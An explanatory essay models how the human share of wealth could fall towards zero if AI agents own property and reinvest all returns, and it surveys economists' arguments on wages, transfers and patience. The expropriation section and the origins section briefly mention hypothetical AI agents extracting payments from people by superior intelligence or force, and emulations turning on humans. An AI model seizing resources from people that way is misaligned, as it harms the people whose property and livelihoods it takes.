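# The shrinking human share of wealth when people spend and AI agents reinvest

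## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

Economists and writers on artificial intelligence have described a future in which machines do all the work and the human share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing, even though nobody takes people's property. Suppose that some AI agents (software systems that pursue goals and act with little human direction) own property and reinvest everything it earns, while people spend part of what their own property earns. The agents' wealth then compounds faster than people's, so the human share falls even if people keep getting richer.

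In a simple example, a household owns $1 million in an index fund, which holds a small slice of every company on a stock market. The fund earns 10 per cent a year. Each year the household spends 60 per cent of its earnings, starting with $60,000 in the first year, and leaves the rest invested. An AI agent runs a company that also starts with $1 million and earns 10 per cent a year, but it reinvests all its profit in more machines. After ten years the household has about $1.48 million and the company about $2.59 million. After thirty years they have about $3.24 million and $17.4 million. The household can then spend more than three times as much a year as at the start, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to less than a sixth.

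The household falls behind because no person owns any part of the AI-run company, not because the company pays no dividends. Many companies pay no dividends today, and their shareholders lose nothing because the retained profit raises the value of their shares. If the index fund held the AI-run company's stock, the $17.4 million would belong to people.

### The terms

Wealth here means the market value of everything that someone can own and sell, such as land, houses, machines, software and shares. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) uses a broader measure, "total wealth", which also includes people's training and their ability to earn wages. Hanson expected these to remain most of all wealth for as long as human intelligence stays productive. Once machines can do all work, the ability to earn wages adds comparatively little, so the narrower definition is more useful.

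Capital is the part of wealth that helps to produce things. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, defines it as everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. The return, r, is the yearly income from a unit of wealth after depreciation and tax. The saving rate, s, is the fraction of returns that owners reinvest, and the spending rate, c, is the fraction of wealth that they consume each year. When returns are the only income, c = (1 − s)r. In the example, the household has r = 10 per cent, s = 40 per cent and c = 6 per cent, while the company has s = 100 per cent and c = 0.

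This household is a rentier, meaning that it lives on income from property rather than from work. The human share, h, is the fraction of all wealth that people own. The rest is AI-held wealth, which AI agents own or ultimately control. A pension fund managed by an AI does not count as AI-held wealth, because the money still belongs to the pensioners.

Full automation is a state in which machines can do all work, so output grows with capital and does not need human labour. Trammell and Patel add the practical condition that capital must be abundant. People may still work in such an economy, and their wages may be very high in absolute terms.

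### From labour-limited to capital-driven growth

A worker with two hands gets good use out of two hammers and very little out of a third. Trammell and Patel use this example to explain why capital accumulation has so far limited itself. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so the return on capital falls. Meanwhile, each worker has more equipment to use, so wages rise. A saver who buys more hammers raises her own income but lowers what other owners earn on theirs. If workers are scarce enough, the owners' combined income falls.

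The textbook formula Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, gives an idea of the size of the effect. If capital grows eightfold while the number of workers stays the same, output only doubles, the return on capital before depreciation falls to a quarter of its old level, and the wage doubles. Capital's share of national income stays at one third. If capital and labour replace each other less easily than in this formula, that share shrinks as capital accumulates, and Trammell and Patel think real economies have mostly worked this way. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly, at least for the United States, that capital is a poor substitute for labour. They therefore disagree with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution prevent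 it. They think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

A capable robot is capital that supplies its own labor. The formula then becomes Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant, so eight times the capital yields eight times the output and the return on capital stays the same. In the older economy, the AI-run company's investment in machines would have helped the household by pushing up wages. Under full automation, the household gets no such benefit, and the company can go on growing at the full rate of return. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that as capital's share of income approaches one, the distribution of capital becomes the only thing that determines who earns what.

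Workers' savings have helped fund growth by paying for new equipment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model what happens when automation erodes the wages those savings come from. Rapid automation can reduce the savings that fund it. But at a point they call "automation breakaway", saving from physical capital and from "artificial labour" (AI that works like labour and accumulates like capital) covers all the investment that further automation requires, so automation can continue without savings from human wages. The model gives a condition for breakaway but no date, and breakaway can happen while people still earn substantial wages.

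Capital-driven growth may not last forever either, because investment does not create more land or raw materials. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources today. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. The return on additional machines would then fall again, but this time landowners would benefit instead of workers.

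### The five assumptions

The claim that the human share keeps falling towards zero depends on the assumption of full automation. While production still needs people, the agents' reinvestment raises wages, and people who save a fixed part of their wages add to human wealth every year in proportion to the size of the economy. The human share may then decline for a while, but it settles above zero. Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's portion of income reaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or if capital grows without bound relative to labour, and he finds the assumptions behind the second condition extreme. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that labour's portion probably does tend to zero, though a few top entertainers might prevent this. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because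 for the scenario to hold approximately, wages only have to become so small a part of most people's income that saving from them hardly adds to human wealth.

People stay rich in this scenario because of a second assumption, that their property is secure. Without it, their share might fall even faster, and the household's wealth would not necessarily keep growing. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, lists several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that everyone will respect private property claims indefinitely and at any scale.

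The third assumption is that AI agents own wealth. Mowshowitz notes that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume instead that people remain the main holders of capital. If people own all of it, h stays at one and only the split among people can change. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with those who were richest at the transition and saved the most. Current legal writing leaves the question of AI ownership open. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses AI-run companies called "A-corps", which would accumulate resources if they succeeded, though an A-corp may have a human owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers agents that create further agents without human instruction and concludes that ordinary property law can assign ownership efficiently, though agents whose owners can't be traced are a harder case.

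The scenario also assumes that people spend a larger fraction of their wealth than the agents do. If both had the same spending rates and returns, their wealth would grow at the same rate and the human share would stay constant. The company in the example is an extreme case because it spends nothing. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, and notes that one can regard this as consumption or as investment. The effect on the human share depends on whether the outlay earns anything later. Electricity for a profitable machine is a business cost, already deducted from the return. Computing power that an agent uses up on something it merely values is spending, and it slows the growth of the agent's wealth just as a holiday slows the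 growth of the household's.

The last assumption is that the household and the company earn similar returns, so spending alone causes the decline. If the household earned 16 per cent against the company's 10, it could spend 6 per cent of its wealth and keep its share. If the company earned more, the household's share would fall even if both spent the same proportion of their wealth. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a related loss, in which one group holds AI capital outside the public stock market and a sudden leap in AI cuts the share of consumption that goes to ordinary households. The owners in that model need not be AIs, and the loss comes suddenly rather than through years of compounding. The model is relevant to who can buy the best assets, but it doesn't establish whether AI agents would hold them.

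### Dilution, impoverishment and expropriation

Dilution is a fall in an owner's share of wealth that happens because others' wealth grows faster, though nothing is taken from the owner. It is the only loss the household in the example suffers. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), thinks almost everyone could live in great abundance while the human share shrinks towards zero. Whether that would be bad is partly a moral question. One reader, replying to the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, found a peaceful decline much less troubling if AI agents deserve a say over the future just as human children do.

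Absolute impoverishment means that people can buy less than before, and it can happen even if AI agents own nothing. For example, a household that spends $120,000 a year when its fund earns $100,000 grows poorer. People who have no property when wages stop are worse off than this household, and Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. A high human share would not help them, since h adds together the wealth of all human owners.

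Rising prices can impoverish people too. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) describes a very large population of AIs that bids up the price of land until food becomes expensive. Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. In Korinek's model, however, human wages and population dwindle to nothing as machines grow more productive, with three exceptions. People survive if AI agents have no property rights, if they have no use for the scarce resources that human consumption requires, or if they need something that only human labour can provide.

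Expropriation is the taking of property without full compensation, whether by force, a change in law, taxes or inflation. A government could expropriate the household by cancelling half of its fund units in the first year, long before dilution had much effect. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, separates the two processes by whether they occur within a system of property rights. Within one, AI agents can gain resources through an initial endowment, higher productivity or greater patience. Outside it, they can use superior intelligence to extract payments from people, or use brute force.

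### Where the idea comes from

An early version of the scenario appears in Hanson's 1994 essay on brain emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Hanson advises people who do not want to be copied in large numbers to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage" with a declining fraction of total wealth. His later growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, showed that consumption per person could rise rapidly while wages collapsed, provided that people kept a fixed fraction of capital. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, called the humans of that world "true rentiers" and worried that the emulations would turn on them.

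In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz brought superhuman machines into the economics of inequality and speculated about a "Malthusian destiny", in which competition for scarce resources pushes living standards down to subsistence. In talks in 2018, Korinek treated people and machines as the same kind of economic entity and named patience as one way machines could gain an advantage.

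The present debate began in May 2024, when Millidge compared humanity to a landed aristocracy on the eve of industrialisation. Rudolf's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* shifted the emphasis to incentives, arguing that societies have less reason to care about people once AI replaces their labour. In January 2025 Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three. In an essay that was online by the first days of 2026, Trammell and Patel expected the heirs of today's rich to own nearly everything. A reader commented that AIs would more likely own the capital and that the human share would fall to roughly zero.

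## How fast does the human share fall when people spend and AI agents reinvest?

How fast the human share falls depends mainly on the fraction of their wealth that people spend each year. The return that people and AI agents earn matters only if it changes that fraction, and the agents' starting wealth affects the timing less than one might expect. These results follow from a model with two owners, one representing all people and the other all AI agents.

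### The share equation

Let H be the wealth of all people and M the wealth of all AI agents. Both groups earn the same return, r. People consume a fraction c of their wealth each year, the agents consume nothing, and for now no wages, taxes or gifts pass between the two groups. Human wealth therefore grows at the rate r − c, and AI-held wealth grows at the rate r:

dH/dt = (r − c)H

dM/dt = rM

Here dH/dt is how fast H changes, in dollars per year. A ratio of two quantities grows at the difference between their growth rates, so H/M changes at the rate (r − c) − r = −c, which doesn't depend on the return r. If people start with 99 times as much as the agents, after t years they own 99 × e^(−ct) times as much, where e is about 2.718.

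Getting from this ratio to the human share, h = H/(H + M), takes one more step. Total wealth earns r, and the only thing that leaves it is human consumption, cH. Since H is a fraction h of the total, total wealth grows at the rate

g = r − ch.

A group's share grows at the rate of the group's own wealth minus the rate of total wealth. For people this is (r − c) − (r − ch), which simplifies to −c(1 − h). Multiplying by h turns this proportional rate into the change in the share itself:

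dh/dt = −c × h(1 − h).

The product h(1 − h) is close to zero when either group owns nearly everything, and it peaks at one quarter when each owns half. If people spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year, their share falls by about 0.04 percentage points a year when they own 99 per cent, and by one percentage point a year when they own half. The fall from 99 to 98 per cent takes nearly 18 years. The decline could go on for decades before anyone noticed it in wealth statistics.

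The equation is easy to adapt if the two groups differ in other ways. If the agents consumed 1 per cent of their wealth, the ratio H/M would fall by 3 per cent a year instead of 4. If they consumed nothing and their rate of return were one percentage point higher than people's, it would fall by 5 per cent a year.

The arithmetic is the same if the second owner is not a machine. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats an economy partly controlled by autonomous AI the same way as a country whose capital partly belongs to foreigners, because in both cases the profits go to someone other than the residents. Its equations take the outsiders' fraction as given, whereas the share equation describes how that fraction changes.

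### From 99 per cent to 1 per cent

Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth, the return is 10 per cent, and people spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year, so they reinvest 60 per cent of their returns. People and AI agents own equal amounts when 99 × e^(−0.04t) = 1, which gives t = ln(99) / 0.04, or about 115 years. By then, human wealth has grown at 6 per cent a year to about 1,000 times its starting level, and AI-held wealth is nearly 100,000 times its starting level.

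These figures treat returns as arriving and compounding continuously. If owners received their returns once a year, equality would come after about 124 years.

The table extends the example and adds a second case, explained below, in which the return is 100 per cent and people still reinvest 60 per cent of it.

| Human share | Years if r = 10%, c = 4% | Years if r = 100%, c = 40% | Human wealth compared with the start | Growth of total wealth if r = 10% |
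|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.04% |
| 90% | 60 | 6 | 36 times | 6.4% |
| 50% | 115 | 11.5 | about 1,000 times | 8% |
| 10% | 170 | 17 | about 27,000 times | 9.6% |
| 1% | 230 | 23 | about 970,000 times | 9.96% |

If the agents start with less wealth, the human share declines later, but it still declines. Agents that began with 0.01 per cent of all wealth instead of 1 per cent would match human wealth after 230 years instead of 115. Each tenfold cut in their starting wealth adds about 58 years. The human share would stay at 100 per cent only if the agents never owned any wealth.

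### Why people fall behind although r exceeds g

Piketty made the inequality r > g famous. When the return on wealth, r, exceeds the growth rate of the economy, g, an owner who reinvests enough of the return grows her wealth faster than the economy. Under full automation, output is proportional to capital, so total wealth also grows at rate g.

In the two-owner model, r exceeds g as long as people own anything and spend anything, because g = r − ch. At the start of the example, r is 10 per cent and g is 6.04 per cent. The human share still falls, because people's wealth grows at r − c, which is 6 per cent. An owner's share rises only if r − c is greater than g, so we cannot tell who is gaining from r > g alone.

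A single household, too small to affect the world's total wealth, can keep its share by reinvesting a fraction g/r of its returns. That fraction is about 60 per cent at the start of the example, 80 per cent when people and agents own equal amounts, and 96 per cent when people own a tenth. People as a whole can't keep their share this way, because reinvesting more also raises g. If the agents consume nothing, people can keep h constant only by spending nothing.

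So far the model has assumed that all people spend at the same rate. In reality their rates differ, which greatly slows the decline in the human share. Suppose half of human wealth belongs to people who spend 7 per cent of it a year, and half to people who spend 1 per cent. The average is 4 per cent at first, as before. But the wealth of the people who spend less grows faster, and after fifty years they own about 95 per cent of human wealth, which brings the average spending rate down to about 1.3 per cent. In this example, it takes about 390 years for agents to own as much as people.

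In a more extreme case, people who own 1 per cent of human wealth spend nothing, and everyone else spends 4 per cent. The human share then settles just below a half instead of approaching zero, because the people who spend nothing begin with almost as much as the agents and their wealth grows as fast. They end up with nearly all human wealth. Trammell made a more general point in a 2026 interview with Patel, saying that owners whose appetite for capital is never satisfied save more than others and so hold most of the wealth in the long run. The human share vanishes only if every person, or every line of heirs, spends a larger fraction of their wealth than the agents do.

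### When faster growth speeds the decline

Full automation might push returns far above 10 per cent. The effect on the human share depends on how people's spending responds.

If people keep reinvesting 60 per cent of their returns, a return of 100 per cent raises their spending to 40 per cent of wealth a year. The ratio H/M then falls ten times as fast and reaches equality after about 11.5 years. Human wealth has still grown about 1,000-fold by then. The multiple at equality is 99^(s/(1 − s)), where s is people's saving rate, so it doesn't depend on the return. A higher return makes the human share fall faster, but doesn't change how wealthy people are when it reaches any given level.

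If people instead go on spending 4 per cent of their wealth each year, equality still takes 115 years, however high the return. At a return of 100 per cent a year, they would reinvest 96 per cent of what they earn, and their wealth would multiply by about 10^48 before the agents caught up. That is more than physical resources could plausibly support, so growth would reach its limits long before then.

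Both habits exist today. A retired couple who live on their dividends and never sell their shares spend a fraction of their returns. American law requires foundations to spend a fraction of their wealth, at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that such a minimum would mean little if returns were many times higher than 5 per cent.

Economic theory allows either habit and everything in between. In textbook models, each household has a rate of impatience, ρ (rho), at which it discounts future satisfaction. A household with ρ = 3 per cent values satisfaction from consumption next year about 3 per cent less than the same satisfaction now. A higher return encourages saving by making waiting more rewarding, but it also encourages spending by making the household richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the two effects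 cancel, and the household spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year whatever the return.

If the satisfaction from extra consumption fades faster than that, the second effect is stronger and spending rises with the return. The standard formula is c = ρ/σ + (1 − 1/σ)r, where σ (sigma) measures how quickly the satisfaction fades and equals 1 when the two effects cancel. With ρ = 2.5 per cent and σ = 1.25, people spend 4 per cent of their wealth when the return is 10 per cent, and 22 per cent when it is 100 per cent. Equality would then come after about 21 years. The example shows that the decline can accelerate even if people save a larger fraction of their returns when returns are high, though evidence on how people save will matter more than the formula.

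The rate of return depends on the units used to measure it. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagined that each robot could build a hundred robots within a year. Measured in robots, the return would be about 10,000 per cent. But if the price of robots were falling fast, the return would be much lower for an investor who wanted to buy meals or concert tickets. The human share doesn't depend on the units as long as both groups hold the same mix of assets, because changing the units multiplies H and M by the same factor.

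If the two groups hold different assets, the gap in returns can matter more than spending. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares widens from 6 to more than 20 percentage points. If people held safe bonds, earned 20 points less than the agents and spent 4 per cent of their wealth a year, their own wealth would shrink, the ratio H/M would fall by 24 per cent a year, and the two groups would have equal wealth in about 19 years.

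### What if AI owners pay people?

The model has so far left out payments between the groups. Suppose that AI agents pay people a fraction τ (tau) of AI-held wealth each year. The payment could consist of wages for human work, taxes that governments pass on, or rents, provided that the rents are not already part of the return on people's property. The equations become

dH/dt = (r − c)H + τM

dM/dt = (r − τ)M

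and the change in the human share is

dh/dt = (1 − h)(τ − ch).

The payment moves wealth from one group to the other, so total wealth still grows at r − ch, while AI-held wealth now grows at r − τ. The human share stops changing when these two rates are equal, which happens at h = τ/c. With τ = 1 per cent and c = 4 per cent, it settles at 25 per cent. People then own one unit of wealth for every three that the agents own, so a payment of 1 per cent of AI-held wealth adds 3 per cent a year to human wealth, and both groups' wealth grows at 9 per cent.

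The result holds only if τ is smaller than c. If the agents pay out at least as large a fraction of their wealth as people consume of theirs, the human share rises towards 100 per cent. In the example, the payment also slows the decline, so the two groups hold equal wealth after about 167 years instead of 115.

When the return is 10 per cent, a payment of 1 per cent of AI-held wealth takes a tenth of everything the agents earn. The payment also has to grow with their wealth, because a fixed sum, even a very large one, soon becomes a negligible fraction of a fortune that grows at nearly 10 per cent a year. If the return rose to 100 per cent and people still reinvested 60 per cent of their returns, a payment of 1 per cent of AI-held wealth would support a human share of only 2.5 per cent. To keep the share at 25 per cent, the agents would still have to pay a tenth of their returns.

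The human share also depends on how much of each payment people spend. The spending rate c covers all their consumption, however they fund it, so τ/c assumes that they save the whole payment in addition to their usual saving. If they spent 4 per cent of their wealth plus 40 per cent of each payment, the share would settle at about 17 per cent. If they spent every payment in full, the share would still fall to zero, though more slowly than with no payments.

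Finally, the payment must come from the agents' wealth. In a note added to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider a flat consumption tax whose proceeds are divided equally, and conclude that capital still becomes completely concentrated in the long run. In the two-owner model, this happens because an agent that never consumes never pays the tax.

### Could human wages last?

Wages have been the main way people without property share in economic growth. Here, wages support the human share only if AI agents pay them from their own wealth. When one person pays another for a haircut, the money stays within human wealth and H does not change. H also stays the same when an AI-run salon employs a human hairdresser and charges human customers enough to cover his wage.

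Patel described the problem as a split between two economies. People might go on paying each other for coffee, dance and conversation because they want a human to provide them. But they would also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money would go to the machines' owners. Little would flow back, because the machine economy would have no use for a human barista. In the model, wages could be high while τ was close to zero.

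While automation is incomplete, τ is not zero, because human work still earns money from production as a whole. In the model by Edhan and Hellman, AI can also make people more productive in the tasks they still do. The dispute is about what happens once automation is complete.

The economist Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind and took part in the same interview, argues that demand for human work could last. He declines to forecast whether it will, but says it might in a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human took part in them. Machines might take over most of a doctor's tasks, for example, but patients might pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print and offered much more when a person had made it than when an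 AI had. When the seller was producing 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI-made print hardly changed. Imas sees this as evidence that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He stresses that economists lack the data to say how many jobs people value in this way.

Trammell's essay for Forethought gives the mathematical version of the argument. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services, and let a consumer's satisfaction be

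u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

If machine-made goods multiply without limit while the supply of human services stays fixed, wages can end up taking nearly all spending, even when machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, each further doubling of the quantity cuts the value of another unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls relative to spending on human services. A mild taste for human work can therefore have a large effect, which standard growth models tend to miss because they combine all goods into a single "output". *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* calls for economists to derive the split between wages and capital income from supply and demand instead of assuming it, and this analysis partly does that.

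Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to approach zero. Like human services, natural beaches, historical artefacts and uncrowded flight paths are things that machines can't multiply, and property owners would collect the income from them. Spending may also go to contests such as war, litigation and marketing, where each side wants more than its rivals however much it already has. In the United States, spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is 1.1 per cent of national output, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6 per cent, so human performance would have to grow enormously to dominate the economy.

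New products are another reason for doubt. In the interview, Trammell imagined an observer in Mongolia long ago who knew only horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. The observer might have predicted that people would spend all their money on singers once horses and yogurt became plentiful. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny part of spending. Human services also take time to enjoy. In the Forethought essay, Trammell notes that if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might decline a worse human performance even for free, because it would take up an evening.

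These arguments are about what human customers want, but the human share of wealth depends more on what AI owners want, and the two sides disagree less about that. Imas said he had no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI with its own welfare to prefer dealing with humans. His case for lasting wages therefore rests on how people would divide their own spending, and it gives little support to a positive τ. Trammell adds that a single owner who always wants more capital could push labour's share of income towards zero, since machines alone would satisfy that owner's demand.

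Wages could still rise in absolute terms. Trammell compares people among machines to Italians in the world economy, who earn more than they would if they were the only people alive, because they can trade with everyone else. But if the wages AI owners pay to people grew at 3 per cent a year while AI-held wealth grew at about 10 per cent, τ would halve every ten years, and the human share would still fall towards zero.

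### Older theories of patient and impatient owners

Economists studied the effect of different saving habits long before they considered AI agents. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some families were more patient than others, society would eventually divide into two classes, with the patient families having as much as they could want and the rest living at subsistence level. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of the conjecture in which the most patient household ends up owning all the capital and the others live on their wages.

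The mechanism depends on a falling return on capital. A household adds to its wealth when the return exceeds its rate of impatience, ρ, and runs its wealth down when the return is lower. Take one household with ρ = 3 per cent and another with ρ = 5 per cent. While capital is scarce and the return is 8 per cent, both save. As they accumulate machines for a limited number of workers to use, the return falls. Once it drops below 5 per cent, the impatient household starts spending its capital, but the patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3 per cent. By then the impatient household has no capital left. In Becker's model, it cannot borrow against future wages, so it lives on what it currently earns.

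Under full automation the return need not fall. According to Hayashi, the standard theory implies that if the interest rate stays constant, households whose impatience is above it see their wealth shrink to zero or to subsistence level, while those whose impatience is below it see their wealth grow without limit. With a return of 10 per cent, the wealth of both households in the example would grow. If each spent a fraction ρ of its wealth, the patient household's wealth would grow at 7 per cent a year and the impatient one's at 5 per cent. The impatient household's share would still go to zero, even as its wealth grew. Ramsey's conjecture therefore still applies to people's share of wealth, but its prediction that the impatient end up with no more than subsistence applies only if returns fall or people become very impatient.

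The theory also assumes that each family line behaves like a single person who lives forever and whose patience never changes. If a household's patience depends on how much it consumes, several households can keep capital in the long run. An AI agent with a fixed goal and no limit on its lifespan would fit the assumption better than most human families do.

New households can also change the result. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add new households that arrive with no capital and that existing households do not provide for. In some cases the most patient households still end up with everything, but in others less patient ones keep some capital too. For average wealth to hold steady while households with no capital keep arriving, existing households must grow richer, so the return must stay above the most patient household's rate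 of impatience. That return may be high enough for less patient households to save too. Population growth would not protect the human share in the same way if full automation already kept the return high, because the AI agents would also earn that return.

A separate line of theory fixes saving rates directly instead of deriving them from patience. In 1962 the Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti described an economy of workers, who receive wages and save a small part of their income, and capitalists, who live on profits and save a larger part. The workers own some of the capital because they save out of their wages. In the long run the capitalists' wealth must grow at the same rate as the economy, so the return equals the growth rate divided by the capitalists' saving rate, however much the workers save. If a is the portion of income that goes to capital, s₁ the workers' saving rate and s₂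 the capitalists', the workers own a fraction

s₁(1 − a) / [a(s₂ − s₁)]

of all capital. If a third of income goes to capital, the workers save 10 per cent and the capitalists save 50 per cent, the workers own half. They save only a fifth as much of each dollar, but they receive all the wages.

Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1966 that the workers could also end up owning practically all the capital. This happens if their saving rate exceeds a × s₂, about 17 per cent in this example, because their wealth then keeps growing faster than the capitalists'. Wages thus give a class that saves less of its income a permanent share of the capital, and sometimes nearly all of it.

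This protection weakens as wages shrink. Pasinetti's economy grows only as fast as its workforce and technology allow, which would no longer be true under full automation. His formula still shows the effect of a smaller wage share, though. With the same saving rates, the workers' share falls from half to about 3 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent of income, and to 0.25 per cent when it receives 99 per cent. Samuelson and Modigliani's threshold also rises, from 17 per cent towards the capitalists' saving rate of 50 per cent. If the capitalists were AI agents that reinvested everything, the threshold would approach 100 per cent.

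## When does a falling share also mean falling wealth?

Human wealth rises whenever people spend less than their property earns. In the two-owner model, it grows at the rate r − c, regardless of how much the AI agents own. If the return r is 10 per cent and the spending rate c is 4 per cent, people get 6 per cent richer each year.

Caplan drew the same contrast in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, where he reworded a gloomy-sounding forecast of Hanson's. In Caplan's version, people still consume far more than they need to survive, while the robots that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to keep running. People do better because they own land, capital and many of the robots, while the robots have only their wages. He called this "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus, who expected growing populations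 to press living standards down. Because Caplan's robots own nothing, his future is better for people than one in which AI agents hold most of the wealth.

With growth on this scale, giving away a small share of wealth would also be enough to make large gifts to everyone. Rudolf calculated that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 70,000-fold, for 1 per cent of it to come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 6 per cent growth a year, the rate for human wealth in the previous section's main example, this would take about 185 years. By then, the human share in that example would have fallen from 99 per cent to about 6 per cent.

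Rudolf measured wealth by its power to buy what people need. Even when the average return is high, households can grow poorer if the things they need become scarce or if they start with too little property.

### How much wealth is enough?

A rich household can choose what fraction of its wealth to spend. A poor one has to pay for food and shelter whatever fraction that takes. Let m be the yearly cost of a household's needs, and suppose that it has no wages and spends nothing beyond m. Its wealth H then changes by

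dH/dt = rH − m.

A household's wealth, H, grows if it is above m/r and shrinks if it is below, where m is the amount the household needs to spend each year and r is the rate of return. To keep its wealth from shrinking, a household that needs $40,000 a year must start with at least $400,000 if the return is 10 per cent, and $2 million if the return is 2 per cent.

The gap between households on either side of the threshold widens quickly. Suppose two households each need $40,000 a year to live on and earn a return of 10 per cent. The one with $500,000 earns $50,000 in the first year, saves $10,000, and has about $800,000 after 14 years. The one with $300,000 earns $30,000, sells $10,000 of its assets to make up the difference, and so earns less the next year. It runs out of money after about 14 years. We can't tell from the human share of world wealth which side of the threshold a household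 is on.

Anything the household buys beyond its needs raises the threshold. If it also spends 4 per cent of its wealth each year on other things, it needs m/(r − c), or about $667,000. If instead the cost of its needs rises by 5 per cent a year, the threshold is m/(r − 0.05), which is $800,000 when the return is 10 per cent. If that cost rises at a rate equal to the return, no finite sum will support the household forever.

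Very high returns would lower the threshold. At 100 per cent a year, $40,000 of capital would cover a year's needs of $40,000. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run a company that aims to automate all work, argue in *Life after work* (2025) that even a small amount of capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. Their argument requires that the capital earns the high return and that the household still owns it when returns rise. A family that has to sell its shares to pay the rent during the transition gains nothing if share prices rise afterwards.

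If the population grows at rate n, wealth per person grows at r − c − n, so rapid population growth can make individuals poorer even while total human wealth rises. Suppose each couple in a family has four children, so that the number of heirs doubles every 30 years. If the family's wealth grows at 6 per cent a year, each heir ends up about three times as rich as each parent was, but if it grows at 1 per cent, each heir ends up with about a third less. For humanity as a whole, this danger seems modest at present because demographers expect the world's population to peak later this century and then decline.

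### People who start with nothing or lose what they had

A high return on capital doesn't help people who have no capital, and many people own little or none. *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that the poorer half of American households hold about 1 per cent of the country's publicly traded shares, and that 42 per cent of Americans held no shares in 2022.

The ability to work is spread much more evenly than ownership of capital. Everyone has one brain, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out, while one person can own any amount of capital. Poor countries have therefore been able to catch up with rich ones by importing modern equipment and making their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end under full automation, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with.

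Barnett and his colleagues concede that people with negligible capital might live "dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", though they consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, where welfare spending has grown along with national income. Mowshowitz writes more bluntly in *Dos Capital* that people who have no capital and whose work has no value will live on transfers or charity, or they will die. He also expects the cost of supporting them to be tiny compared with total wealth. In both accounts, there would be enough money to support these people, but their survival would depend on someone deciding to share it.

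Families that start with capital can lose it. Today an heir who squanders a fortune can go back to work. If his children save $10,000 a year from their wages and earn 5 per cent on it, they have more than $650,000 after 30 years. If wages barely cover food, they can't save anything, so they can't rebuild the fortune at any rate of return. Trammell and Patel conclude that neither the spender nor his heirs could ever recover from a "splurge". They suggest that governments might have to cap how fast people may spend their wealth.

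Barnett explains why wages might fall so low. In an economy where only humans can work, wages can't stay below what it costs to stay alive, because workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. Once AIs can do the same jobs, the loss of human workers no longer makes labour scarce, so wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which could be far below the price of a person's food. People would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less by doing those tasks than AIs would. But Barnett points out that this guarantees only that trade benefits both sides, not that people gain enough to live on. He estimated the chance that wages fall below subsistence within a hundred years at about two in three.

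### Things that machines cannot multiply

A smaller share of wealth can mean getting less of something whose total amount cannot grow. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, lists land and physical space, energy, raw materials, original art and historical artefacts as things that investment cannot reproduce. It argues that relative prices are what matter, and that the price of energy may well rise relative to other goods, in response to technologists who predict that everything will become far cheaper.

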